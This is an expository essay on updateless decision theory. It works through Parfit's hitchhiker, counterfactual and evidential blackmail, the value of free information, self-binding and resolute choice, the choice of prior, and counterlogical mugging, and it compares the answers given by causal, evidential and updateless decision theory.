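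Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but no boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city for $1,000, which the agent would have to withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

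Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT have nothing to gain by paying, so they don't. Because they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. If the driver judges both honest and dishonest promises correctly 99% of the time, the policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for promising and then refusing. A UDT agent therefore pays when it reaches the city.

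Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to taking one of the two transparent boxes. The payoffs do match if $1,001,000 is subtracted from each one in the box problem, assuming that the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty. Taking only the full large box then becomes a loss of $1,000, the same as paying the driver; taking both full boxes becomes zero, the same as refusing to pay; and finding the large box empty becomes a loss of $1,000,000, the same as being left behind.

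Many people nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the person facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that intuitions may differ because the money is visible in the boxes case and dying in the desert is horrible, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. If the passenger cares about keeping promises, refusing is worse for them than the payoff table shows, and a follower of CDT might also pay. The hitchhiker case tests updating only if the agent cares about nothing except money and survival.

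### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which UDT recommends that an agent refuse to pay. An artificial agent has become rich by trading stocks. A researcher obtains its source code and can use it to predict the agent's actions perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million during that day. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

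Suppose the agent receives a message proving that the virus is out. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. A follower of CDT pays, and so does a follower of EDT, since neither act is evidence of anything that would change these figures. Before the message, the comparison is different:

| Policy if the virus is out | Does the researcher release it? | Result for the agent |
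|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | −$100 million |
| Refuse | No | $0 |

A UDT agent chooses to refuse. If the researcher predicts perfectly and acts on the prediction, the agent never has to carry out the refusal.

The choice is harder if the researcher makes mistakes, because a UDT agent may then actually see the message and lose $150 million by refusing. Suppose the researcher releases the virus with probability d against agents that pay and with probability e against agents that refuse. In millions of dollars, paying costs 100d on average and refusing costs 150e, so refusing is better if e is less than two-thirds of d. If the researcher releases the virus regardless of what the agent would do, then d equals e and the agent's policy has no effect on what it sees. The condition for agreement then holds again, and a UDT agent pays, as the others do.

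The same reasoning can lead a UDT agent to carry out threats of its own. LessWrong gives the example of a woman who warns a man that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals a little anyway, and retaliating would now only cost her more. Suppose the theft costs her $100 and retaliation another $300, and that being known to retaliate lowers the chance of theft from 50% to 5%. Her expected loss is then $20 if she is someone who retaliates and $50 if she isn't. Standard game theory rules out her plan because it requires subgame perfection, meaning that every part of a plan must be worth carrying out when the time comes. UDT drops this requirement. Dropping it doesn't settle what happens when two UDT agents threaten each other, because each one's best policy depends on the other's.

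### A separate dispute from the one over Newcomb's problem

In all the cases so far where UDT departs from updating, CDT and EDT agree. This suggests that the dispute over updating is separate from the one over causes and evidence. Another case from Soares and Fallenstein, evidential blackmail, helps separate the two disputes.

A trading agent assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who predicts the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: when there is no scandal and the agent would pay on receiving the message, and when there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message, but doesn't say which situation the agent is in.

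Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A follower of EDT pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A follower of CDT refuses because the scandal has or hasn't already happened and paying can't change that. Before the message arrives, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. UDT therefore refuses, agreeing with CDT here.

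| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, after a forecast of rain | Carry it | Carry it | Carry it |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Card game, after a low card | Show it | Show it | Hide it |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual blackmail, virus released | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
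| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Evidential blackmail, after the message | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

The UDT column assumes that forecasts depend on the agent's policy. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent has only one situation to plan for, so updating makes no difference, and the disagreement is between CDT and EDT. When the boxes are transparent, CDT and EDT agree, but UDT gives a different answer because the agent plans for the observation instead of updating on it.

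The two disputes can therefore combine in different ways. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that every theory that updates has an updateless version, which makes the choices the agent's past self would have committed to. An updateless version of EDT would refuse to pay in evidential blackmail, because a policy of paying after the message, judged before it arrives, is no evidence about whether a scandal will occur. An updateless version of CDT would refuse in counterfactual blackmail, provided that it chooses its policy before the researcher obtains its code.

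Updateless CDT still isn't the same as UDT. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, the researcher works from the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher takes the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent expects that rewriting itself now wouldn't affect the copy the researcher is studying, or whether the blackmail comes. If it does come, paying is $50 million cheaper than refusing. In one version of the case, the agent would even spend $49 million to stop someone from installing a patch that made it refuse. Choosing a policy earlier doesn't help, because the copy is causally separate from the agent at every moment of the agent's existence. A UDT agent refuses, because it treats the copy's decision and its own as outputs of the same computation.

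## Whether to keep to the policy once the evidence is in

After tails, a UDT agent hands Omega $100 and knows that it will get nothing back. The usual defence of this treats dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality. For counterfactual mugging, the argument has three premises:

1. Judged from before the toss, the best policy was to pay after tails.
2. The agent's values have not changed since then.
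3. A rational agent does not depart from the best plan merely because it has reached a branch that it could foresee.

If all of these are true, the agent should pay.

The premise about the best policy is mostly arithmetic, since paying was worth $4,950 and refusing was worth nothing, though it also depends on the prior and on Omega's forecast varying with the policy. In Nesov's story, however, the agent hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, so it never made a plan. "Best" here means best by the probabilities the agent would have used if asked before the toss. Anyone who thinks people are bound only by plans they actually make will reject the argument at this point.

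The premise about values excludes some easier cases. Ulysses expected the Sirens to distort what he wanted, so he had good reason to distrust his later choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an agent who now cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and expects to care only about money later. The agent that meets Omega values a dollar as much as it did before, and only its probabilities have changed. So the premise is true, but it doesn't settle which probabilities the agent should use.

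Most of the dispute is about the foreseen branch. The obvious objection to paying is that the agent now knows the coin landed tails, so it knows that paying only costs it $100. A well-informed friend would tell it to keep the money, and the agent already knows everything the friend could know. Defenders of paying reply that this knowledge gives the agent no reason to revise the plan. Before the toss, it could work out that it would come to know exactly this if the coin landed tails, and the policy's value of $4,950 already includes the loss. Finding out that Omega had lied, however, would be a reason to reconsider. The objector can answer that the policy looked good only because the $5,000 expected from heads outweighed the $50 expected loss from tails, and that the agent is now certain heads didn't happen, even though it could foresee that it might learn this.

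Each side tends to assume what it wants to prove. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni considers the claim that one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money even from the point of view of someone who can see into both transparent boxes. He replies that it makes the most money only when judged by the prior, which leaves open what the boxes contain, and this person already knows what they contain. Meacham answers the opposite complaint, that people should do what seems reasonable on their current credences (degrees of belief), not their initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current credences, the complaint assumes the theory it is meant to support. Both charges of circularity seem fair to me, so each side needs independent support for its premise.

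### Whether an earlier plan has any authority

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden holds that rationality applies to a person at a moment, a "time-slice", and not to the person as extended through time. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman quotes the book's two central claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that when you work out what attitudes you ought to have now, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. On this view, the plan you made yesterday is like advice from someone who shares your goals but knows less than you do.

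On Hedden's view, the agent should act on the evidence it has now, which after tails means keeping the $100. The view is not a defence of updating as such, though. It conflicts with conditionalization, the rule for updating, because that rule also links different times.

DiGiovanni applies the view to UDT. He treats you before and after you see the transparent boxes as two decision-makers with roughly the same values but different evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one to leave the $1,000, it should, and we don't need UDT to explain why. If it can't, its intention doesn't oblige the later one to leave the money, just as your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. The two decision-makers may do badly together even if neither makes a mistake.

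DiGiovanni compares Parfit's hitchhiker to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, since you are already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks you are in the same position at the cash machine. But the comparison leaves out the driver's forecast in the desert, which was about what you would do, not what your mother would do. If the rescue had depended on a forecast about her, a UDT agent in her place would burn the $5, and her case would be as disputed as yours.

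Other philosophers think that decisions do constrain later conduct. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that someone who acts on an earlier decision remains in rational control, rather than being moved by some mechanism, and that the decision appears to have authority over her. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement that spans time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans.

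DiGiovanni answers that in everyday cases either nothing relevant changes between the intention and the act, or the earlier decision already determines what happens. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home. Someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. These examples show that people carry out plans, but in neither does the person learn that the plan's benefits lie in a world that isn't actual, which is what makes counterfactual mugging hard.

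### Higher average winnings

If a thousand people who would pay Omega and a thousand who would refuse all play the game, and half of each group see tails, the payers win $4.95 million in total and the refusers win nothing. Philosophers call this kind of challenge, familiar from Newcomb's problem, "Why ain'cha rich?". Defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is self-consistent. *Newcomb University*, a comic dialogue, mocks such replies by describing experts in avoiding electric shocks who are the only people on campus who get shocked.

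There is a better reply when the agent has already seen the evidence. Among people who see tails, those who refuse to pay end up $100 richer than those who pay. With transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, 990 out of 1,000 one-boxers find the large box full and leave with $1,000,000. Only 10 out of 1,000 two-boxers find it full, but they leave with $1,001,000. So one-boxers do better on average, although two-boxers do better than one-boxers who have seen the same thing. Whether to compare everyone or only people with the same evidence is the original question of whether to update.

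Meacham gives the argument a more specific basis. In his view, it counts against a theory that its followers can expect beforehand to end up richer by doing one thing, yet do something else when the time comes. This applies to a follower of EDT who hasn't yet seen the transparent boxes. It doesn't apply if the agent's initial credences already include what the boxes contain, because such an agent never expected to gain by one-boxing.

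The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticises functional decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, devised a case called Bomb in which keeping to the policy has far worse consequences. In one version, you are the last person alive and must take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if it forecast that you would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. A policy of going right therefore almost certainly leaves you with the cleaning, while a policy of going left almost certainly means you find the left box empty. Judged before you see the boxes, going left is better unless burning to death is about 10²⁴ times as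 bad as cleaning, so under both FDT and UDT you should take the box with the bomb.

MacAskill treats this as a decisive objection. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, also thinks the theory is wrong. On his blog he presents a separate case in which you shouldn't follow a plan even though it maximises expected utility and you are sure you will follow it. A contributor to the discussion around *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* complains that critics make other theories look better only by turning to worlds with a probability of zero. The complaint would be fair if the predictor were perfect, but in Bomb the probability is tiny, not zero. A defender can add that people accept much larger risks of death to save an hour. But they accept those risks before they know the outcome, whereas in Bomb you can already see the bomb when you choose.

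Critics can agree that it is good to be the kind of person who would go left and still deny that going left is rational. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long online exchange, lists this possible difference between the best act and the best type of agent as the first of four points in dispute.

### Free information

An agent that updates can have reason to avoid free evidence, which seems perverse. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

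The proof is short. For an act a and an observation x, let V(a, x) be the sum over worlds of P(w and x) × U(w, a). An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for every x, so it can expect

max over a of [Σ V(a, x)],

where the sum runs over observations. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each x separately, so it can expect

Σ [max over a of V(a, x)].

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first. In the umbrella example, the average loss is 2 units if you always carry the umbrella, 3 if you always leave it at home, and 1.36 if you listen to the forecast. The free forecast is therefore worth 0.64 units. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the theorem to tax policy. A government that can pick the best tax scheme for each US state will raise at least as much total income as one that has to use a single scheme everywhere.

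The proof assumes that V(a, x) is the same whether or not the agent looks. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes several cases that break the proof, including the earlier one in which a follower of EDT is offered a look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. The predictor took the agent's response to this offer into account. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent can expect $990,000 by taking one box without looking, but only $11,000 if it looks and then takes both, so looking costs it $979,000.

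Good's formula gives a different answer because it uses the agent's present probability that the box is full. An agent that plans to take one box without looking puts that probability at 99%. The formula then gives looking a value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, as if the agent could keep the one-boxer's chance of a full box and still take both. But for an agent that will take both boxes after looking, the chance of a full box is only 1%. A CDT agent doesn't mind looking, since it takes both boxes either way.

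An agent that chooses by policy gains $10 on average from looking, because it can then plan to take both boxes if the large one is empty. In general, looking gives the agent more policies to choose from and removes none, so it can't lower the value of the best policy, provided nothing else in the world depends on whether the agent looks.

That last condition can fail. In another of Schwarz's cases, you choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if it forecast that you would look, or $2 in the white box if it forecast that you wouldn't, and left the other box empty. A policy chooser doesn't look and takes the white box, because being someone who looks would cost it about $1.

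Followers of EDT can also lose money by acting on what a predictor tells them, even when the predictor has no influence on the events it forecasts. Meacham describes an example from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Given either announcement, the Red Sox bet leaves you $1 better off than the Yankees bet, so a follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. A policy chooser does the same, because the best policy is to bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor announces.

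Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing the advice to look before you leap with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On their account, looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. In one of their examples, which involves no predictor, an unmarked clock has a single hand with 60 possible positions, and a glance narrows the position down only to within one step on either side. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each of which pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells you that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is even and buy the bet on even, which loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, so you always buy the losing bet after looking.

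A policy chooser could profit from the same glance. The evidence "52, 53 or 54" arises only when the hand is at 53, so the best policy for that evidence is to bet on odd, which gains 40 cents. The updating agent goes wrong because it conditions on the hand being at 52, 53 or 54, and not on the fact that it received that evidence. Following the better policy may not require an agent to know exactly what it has seen. Ahmed and Salow argue that evidence can guide an agent that doesn't know what its evidence is, and their updating agent already bets differently at 52 and at 53.

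An opponent of UDT can accept all of this and still refuse to pay Omega. An agent that avoids looking in the opaque box may just be recognising that, for an agent like itself, looking comes with a smaller chance of a million dollars. The failures of Good's theorem do show that updating agents sometimes want to keep their later selves ignorant and would pay to do so.

### Binding and rewriting oneself

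Followers of CDT or EDT would also pay to control their later selves. With the earlier figures for Parfit's hitchhiker, such an agent in the desert should give up to $979,010 for a device that forces it to pay on arrival. An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would do that instead of buying the device. Many defenders of UDT conclude that updating is unstable, and that an agent might as well start with the rule it would end up choosing.

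Brian Skyrms asked when a decision rule would recommend itself if an agent used it to choose between rules. Meacham considers this question for agents that expect to update by conditionalization, keep the same values and almost never depart from their rule. Even for these agents, neither EDT nor CDT always recommends itself. An agent that follows EDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would prefer to follow a rule that takes one box whatever it sees. CDT fails to recommend itself in Satan's Apple, a case where the agent learns nothing that matters.

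*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece never causes the expulsion and always gets her more apple. If her present choice has no influence on her later ones, then under CDT she should take every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would do better to take none, and better still to take only the first hundred.

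Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rational to take each piece. They argue that if every choice is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism, and that a rule about whole sequences of choices would not motivate anyone, because people face decisions one at a time. Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop. Agents who can't may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

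Meacham thinks this excuse fails. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem, and her success doesn't excuse a theory that leads the original Eve to disaster. He compares the excuse with a response to another case, in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and waits for him there. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving, but that doesn't help a man without such a coin. It would be unfair to blame a decision theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid, but Meacham shows that some rules keep Eve in the Garden even when she can't bind herself.

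His own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. A comprehensive strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of the agent's credences, its utilities and its options at the time. The value of s is

Σ P₀(w if s) × U₀(w),

where P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and the "if" may be causal or evidential. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. What it has learned still matters, because its current credences are part of that problem, but they play no part in ranking the strategies. (In Satan's Apple there is no best strategy, since Eve could always take one more piece, so Meacham lets her settle for one that is good enough.) The theory is very close to UDT, except that it includes no claim about computations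 that occur in several places.

Meacham admits that such rules also have awkward results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but would start drinking if she went. The strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" has a higher value than staying at home, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. UDT has the same problem if the modeller scores policies assuming the agent will carry them out when it might not.

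The argument from self-rewriting has a further limit, which is that updating agents who rewrote themselves wouldn't become agents that judge everything by a prior from before all their evidence. A follower of CDT rewrites itself to influence forecasts that predictors have yet to make, so it has no reason to cover forecasts based on its old code, as the retro blackmail case showed. A follower of EDT that rewrites itself after learning how a coin landed will judge its new rule by what it then knows. DiGiovanni accepts that it might be reasonable to convince yourself of updatelessness in advance. He objects to extending that reasoning to situations where no earlier self existed to want the commitment, as when the argument appeals to what you would have wanted before you knew whether you would exist.

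### Resolve, commitment and loyalty

According to Meacham, "binding oneself" can mean either having an extra option that fixes one's later conduct or having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argued that something like the second, which philosophers call resolute choice, is rational. A resolute agent sticks to its plan even when departing from it would look better. Meacham notes that in Satan's Apple, theories of this kind require Eve to stop if she had planned to, whereas cohesive decision theory only permits her to.

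It is easy to confuse UDT with these other ways of getting an agent to keep to a policy:

| | Why the agent pays Omega after tails | Does it need to do anything before the toss? | Does it pay if it first hears of the deal after tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | It has removed the option of refusing, or attached a penalty to it | Yes | No |
| Self-modification | It has replaced its decision rule | Yes | Only if the new rule already covers such deals |
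| Resolute choice | It planned to pay and keeps to its plans | Yes | No |
| UDT | Paying belongs to the policy that is best under the prior | No | Yes |

Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice involves a clash of perspectives, because it seems compelling when one looks at the whole sequence of choices, but the agent has to act from a point within it. A resolute agent might try to reduce this conflict by asking, when the time comes to act, whether the plan has left it better off than having no plan would have. The hitchhiker in the city can say yes, because he would probably have died in the desert without the plan to pay. The agent that sees tails can't, since it would still have its $100 without the plan. So someone could accept resolute choice with this restriction, pay the driver and refuse Omega.

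One can also follow UDT's recommendations while accepting a standard theory of what is rational. A person could resolve once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Afterwards she pays the driver and refuses blackmail out of loyalty to her earlier self, much as she might keep a promise to a friend. She can accept CDT's conclusion that paying now gains her nothing. She doesn't have to believe that her choice changes an old forecast or benefits people in worlds that never came about. Even in Bomb, a person who has had terrible luck can go left to keep her word, knowing what will happen to her.

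Whether people can keep to the policy once the evidence is in is partly a question of psychology. DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them, and finds it hard to imagine resolving to take one box, seeing the money in both, and then feeling worse about taking it all. Someone who first hears of Omega's deal after the coin has landed also has no promise to be loyal to, so she has to ask what an earlier self would have promised. But her earlier selves knew different things and would have promised different things, and loyalty alone isn't enough to decide which of them to obey.

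## Which prior the policy is judged by

After tails, an agent that faces Omega knows the coin did not land heads. A UDT agent pays anyway, because it judges the policy of paying by a probability of heads that it no longer holds. Let p be that earlier probability. With Nesov's amounts and a reliable forecast, the ex ante value of paying is

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

dollars, and refusing is worth nothing. The agent should pay only if p is above 100/10,100, or 1/101, which is about 0.0099. If p is 50%, the policy gains $4,950 on average. If p is 1%, it gains $1, and if p is 0.5%, it loses $49.50.

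Two agents could therefore see the same coin land tails, want the same things and agree about every fact of their situation, yet under UDT one would pay and the other refuse because they started with different priors. Agents that update also start with different priors, but here the shared evidence would make them agree completely.

### Evidence that arrives before the toss

An agent's probability for heads may change several times before the toss. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and his co-authors imagine that Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Omega first tosses it as a demonstration, then makes the toss that counts. Suppose you watch 200 demonstration tosses all land tails. Your probability of heads on the next toss falls from 1/2 to 1/202, which is below the threshold. The toss that counts also lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100.

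Whether a UDT agent pays depends on what Omega would have done after heads. Suppose Omega would have asked what the agent would do after seeing this same demonstration. Then the agent's response to 200 tails affects the payoff only in worlds where the demonstration produced 200 tails, so the agent can use the updated probability of heads, 1/202. At that probability, paying loses $50 on average, so the agent refuses.

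Omega might instead have averaged over every demonstration you could have seen, and given you the $10,000 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Refusing after 200 tails would then lower your chance of the prize in worlds where the coin favours heads. Given 200 tails, a policy of paying costs $99.50 on average, but it adds $5,000 to the policy's value through those other worlds. The agent pays whatever the demonstration shows. (Demski and his co-authors use smaller sums, but the reasoning is the same.)

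So a UDT agent does respond to evidence. If Omega takes the demonstration into account when making its forecast, the agent treats the demonstration as an updating agent would; otherwise, the agent disregards it. But this works only if the prior already correctly describes how Omega makes its forecasts.

### A prior with lizards in it

In a textbook problem, the description of the problem gives the prior, but a real agent has to find out what problem it faces. Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that this requires a broad prior, one that gives some weight to a great many possible worlds. Some of those worlds will be very strange, and an agent that never updates will keep counting them in its decisions whatever it observes.

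His example is Lizard World. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance to ordinary life on Earth and a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward any agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. The possible deal with Omega then contributes half of $4,950, or $2,475, to the value of paying. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent refuses Omega, even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard. A larger reward can offset a lower prior probability of Lizard World. If that probability is one in a million, a reward of $5 billion is enough to make the agent refuse.

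This problem has the same structure as the No-mega case, but a broad prior will contain many such beings, and the agent can't solve the problem by investigating. LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) accordingly describes UDT as working well for well-defined problems with high prior probability, but "in some senses" not learning.

A commenter on Demski's essay objected that updating agents have the same trouble, since one might start out nearly certain that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can at least lower the probability of the god, whereas only the prior probability of the lizards matters to UDT. The reply is weaker if the god leaves no traces, because nothing the agent sees would count against him. But in many cases evidence gives an updating agent a remedy that a UDT agent lacks.

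One option is to update the prior after a delay. Under a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent always follows UDT, but with a prior that includes its older observations and leaves out recent ones. If the delay were a year, the agent would pay Omega when the coin was tossed last week, but it would ignore a lizard world that it had ruled out long ago.

The delay has a drawback if Omega returns every week with the same coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in each week for which it predicted payment. An agent with a one-year delay pays for a year and then stops. By the original prior, paying in each later week was also worth $4,950, so the agent at the start would want to prevent its later self from updating. Conflicts of this kind were a main reason for adopting UDT. Demski expected readers to feel foolish about paying for the hundredth time,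 but several commenters didn't, and one compared the case to a single request for a recurring payment. The expected-value calculation supports them, and Demski came to regard the lizards as the better example.

A defender of UDT can say that an agent must trust its prior, since the prior is its best description of the world. Demski answers that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs. *Understanding Trust* has a theorem that supports the defender. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that involves self-modification there is another that behaves identically without it. But the proof ranks policies by the agent's own prior, so it gives no reason to trust that prior to someone who doubts it.

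### Possibilities the agent never considered

A prior can also omit a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), study agents that become aware of a possibility only after settling on a policy. Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice and a predictor each dare or swerve. The predictor moves first, but he forecasts Alice's policy perfectly and chooses his best response to it. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

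If Alice would dare whatever the predictor did, he swerves and she gets 0, so always daring is her best policy. But if there is a probability c that he is crazy and will dare regardless, always daring has an expected value of −10c. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. So she should be willing to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and adopts the policy of always daring. She then sees the predictor dare, which makes her think of the possibility. If she is a closed-minded updateless agent, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had over all the possibilities she now recognises, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If she decides that she should have given each kind of predictor a probability of 1/2, always daring was worth −5,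 so she swerves.

This differs from updating. An agent that updated would swerve as soon as it saw the predictor dare, because −1 is better than −10. Open-minded Alice swerves only if c is above 1/10 in her revised prior. If c were 1/20, she would dare and crash, because a policy of daring does better against normal predictors.

A normal predictor can exploit open-mindedness. If he foresees that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve when he dares, he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Alice could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising would make her exploitable, but by her revised prior, this lowers her average payoff by 4 units. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid exploitation. They would keep the best policy and accept some exploitation.

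Their proposal needs a rule for the prior that the agent "should have had". One candidate keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses fixed when a new one is added, but this fails if the new hypothesis bears on the old ones. For example, someone who gives heads and tails equal weight and then thinks of two-headed coins should shift towards heads. Becoming aware of new possibilities also doesn't help with Lizard World, where the agent had the lizards in mind from the start and gave them too much weight. Macé and colleagues note that agents may also discover better principles for setting priors, but leave that case for later work.

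### When the coin is a digit of π

Omega could use the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. It would ask for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, it would give $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. This case is called counterlogical mugging or logical counterfactual mugging. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega asks you to pay.

In standard probability theory, mathematical truths have probability 1 and falsehoods have probability 0. A perfect reasoner knows all of mathematics before it observes anything, so its prior gives "the digit is even" a probability of 0. By that prior, paying loses $100 for certain, and the perfect reasoner refuses even if it follows UDT. Someone who has never calculated the digit would start at 1/2 and value the policy of paying at $4,950, as with the coin. To keep to that policy after working out the digit, an agent has to be updateless about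 mathematics as well as coins, judging the policy by the probabilities it had before doing the calculation.

Choosing the moment is now even harder. Demski observes that the case for paying is persuasive for a digit far along in the expansion, but less so for earlier digits. The first digit after the decimal point is 1, and few people would give Omega $100 on the grounds that it might have been even, though each of them once didn't know what it was.

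Judging the policy by the agent's earliest beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has barely started to think when it forms them. *Understanding Trust* starts from logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. The method is meant to make the probabilities hard to exploit by betting against them, taking into account how much computation the bettor would need. Early on, however, the probabilities can be almost anything. An agent might start by giving "the digit is even" a probability of 0.5%, and refuse for no good reason. Dai's "mathematical intuition" is meant to estimate how Omega's forecast depends on the agent's policy, and those early estimates might also be absurd.

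Later beliefs are more sensible, but by then the agent may have worked out the digit. Understanding Omega's program can take a longer calculation than finding the digit, and then there is no point in the agent's reasoning at which it understands the program but doesn't yet know the digit.

Another problem is that the possible observations a UDT agent must plan for can be too large for it to assign them probabilities. Thinking gives an agent no new sensory data, so *Understanding Trust* replaces the observation with the agent's complete set of beliefs, and a policy then assigns an action to every such set. But a statement that lists all the probabilities a logical inductor currently assigns is much longer than any statement to which it assigns one, so the agent has no probabilities for the sets of beliefs its policy covers. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra constraints on these long statements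 that would supply the missing probabilities. Demski and his co-authors think this deals with the size problem but leaves others open, including how to extend sensible beliefs about the consequences of acting to statements that long.

### Choosing a policy partway through the reasoning

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski explored a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy early in its reasoning, and that policy determines how it uses later conclusions. For instance, an agent could adopt the rule "pay if the digit turns out to be odd" after it understands Omega's offer but before it calculates the digit. It can then calculate the digit and still follow the rule. The agent loses no knowledge by choosing early, so its policy can also include giving the calculated digit if a quiz host asks for it.

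It is hard to know when the agent should stop reasoning and choose a policy. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are chaotic, and if it chooses too late, it already knows things it needed to be updateless about. Richard Ngo asked in a comment why the agent couldn't begin with an even earlier stage of reasoning and use its beliefs from then. But those beliefs are likely to be worse, and someone would still have to decide when that earlier stage should end.

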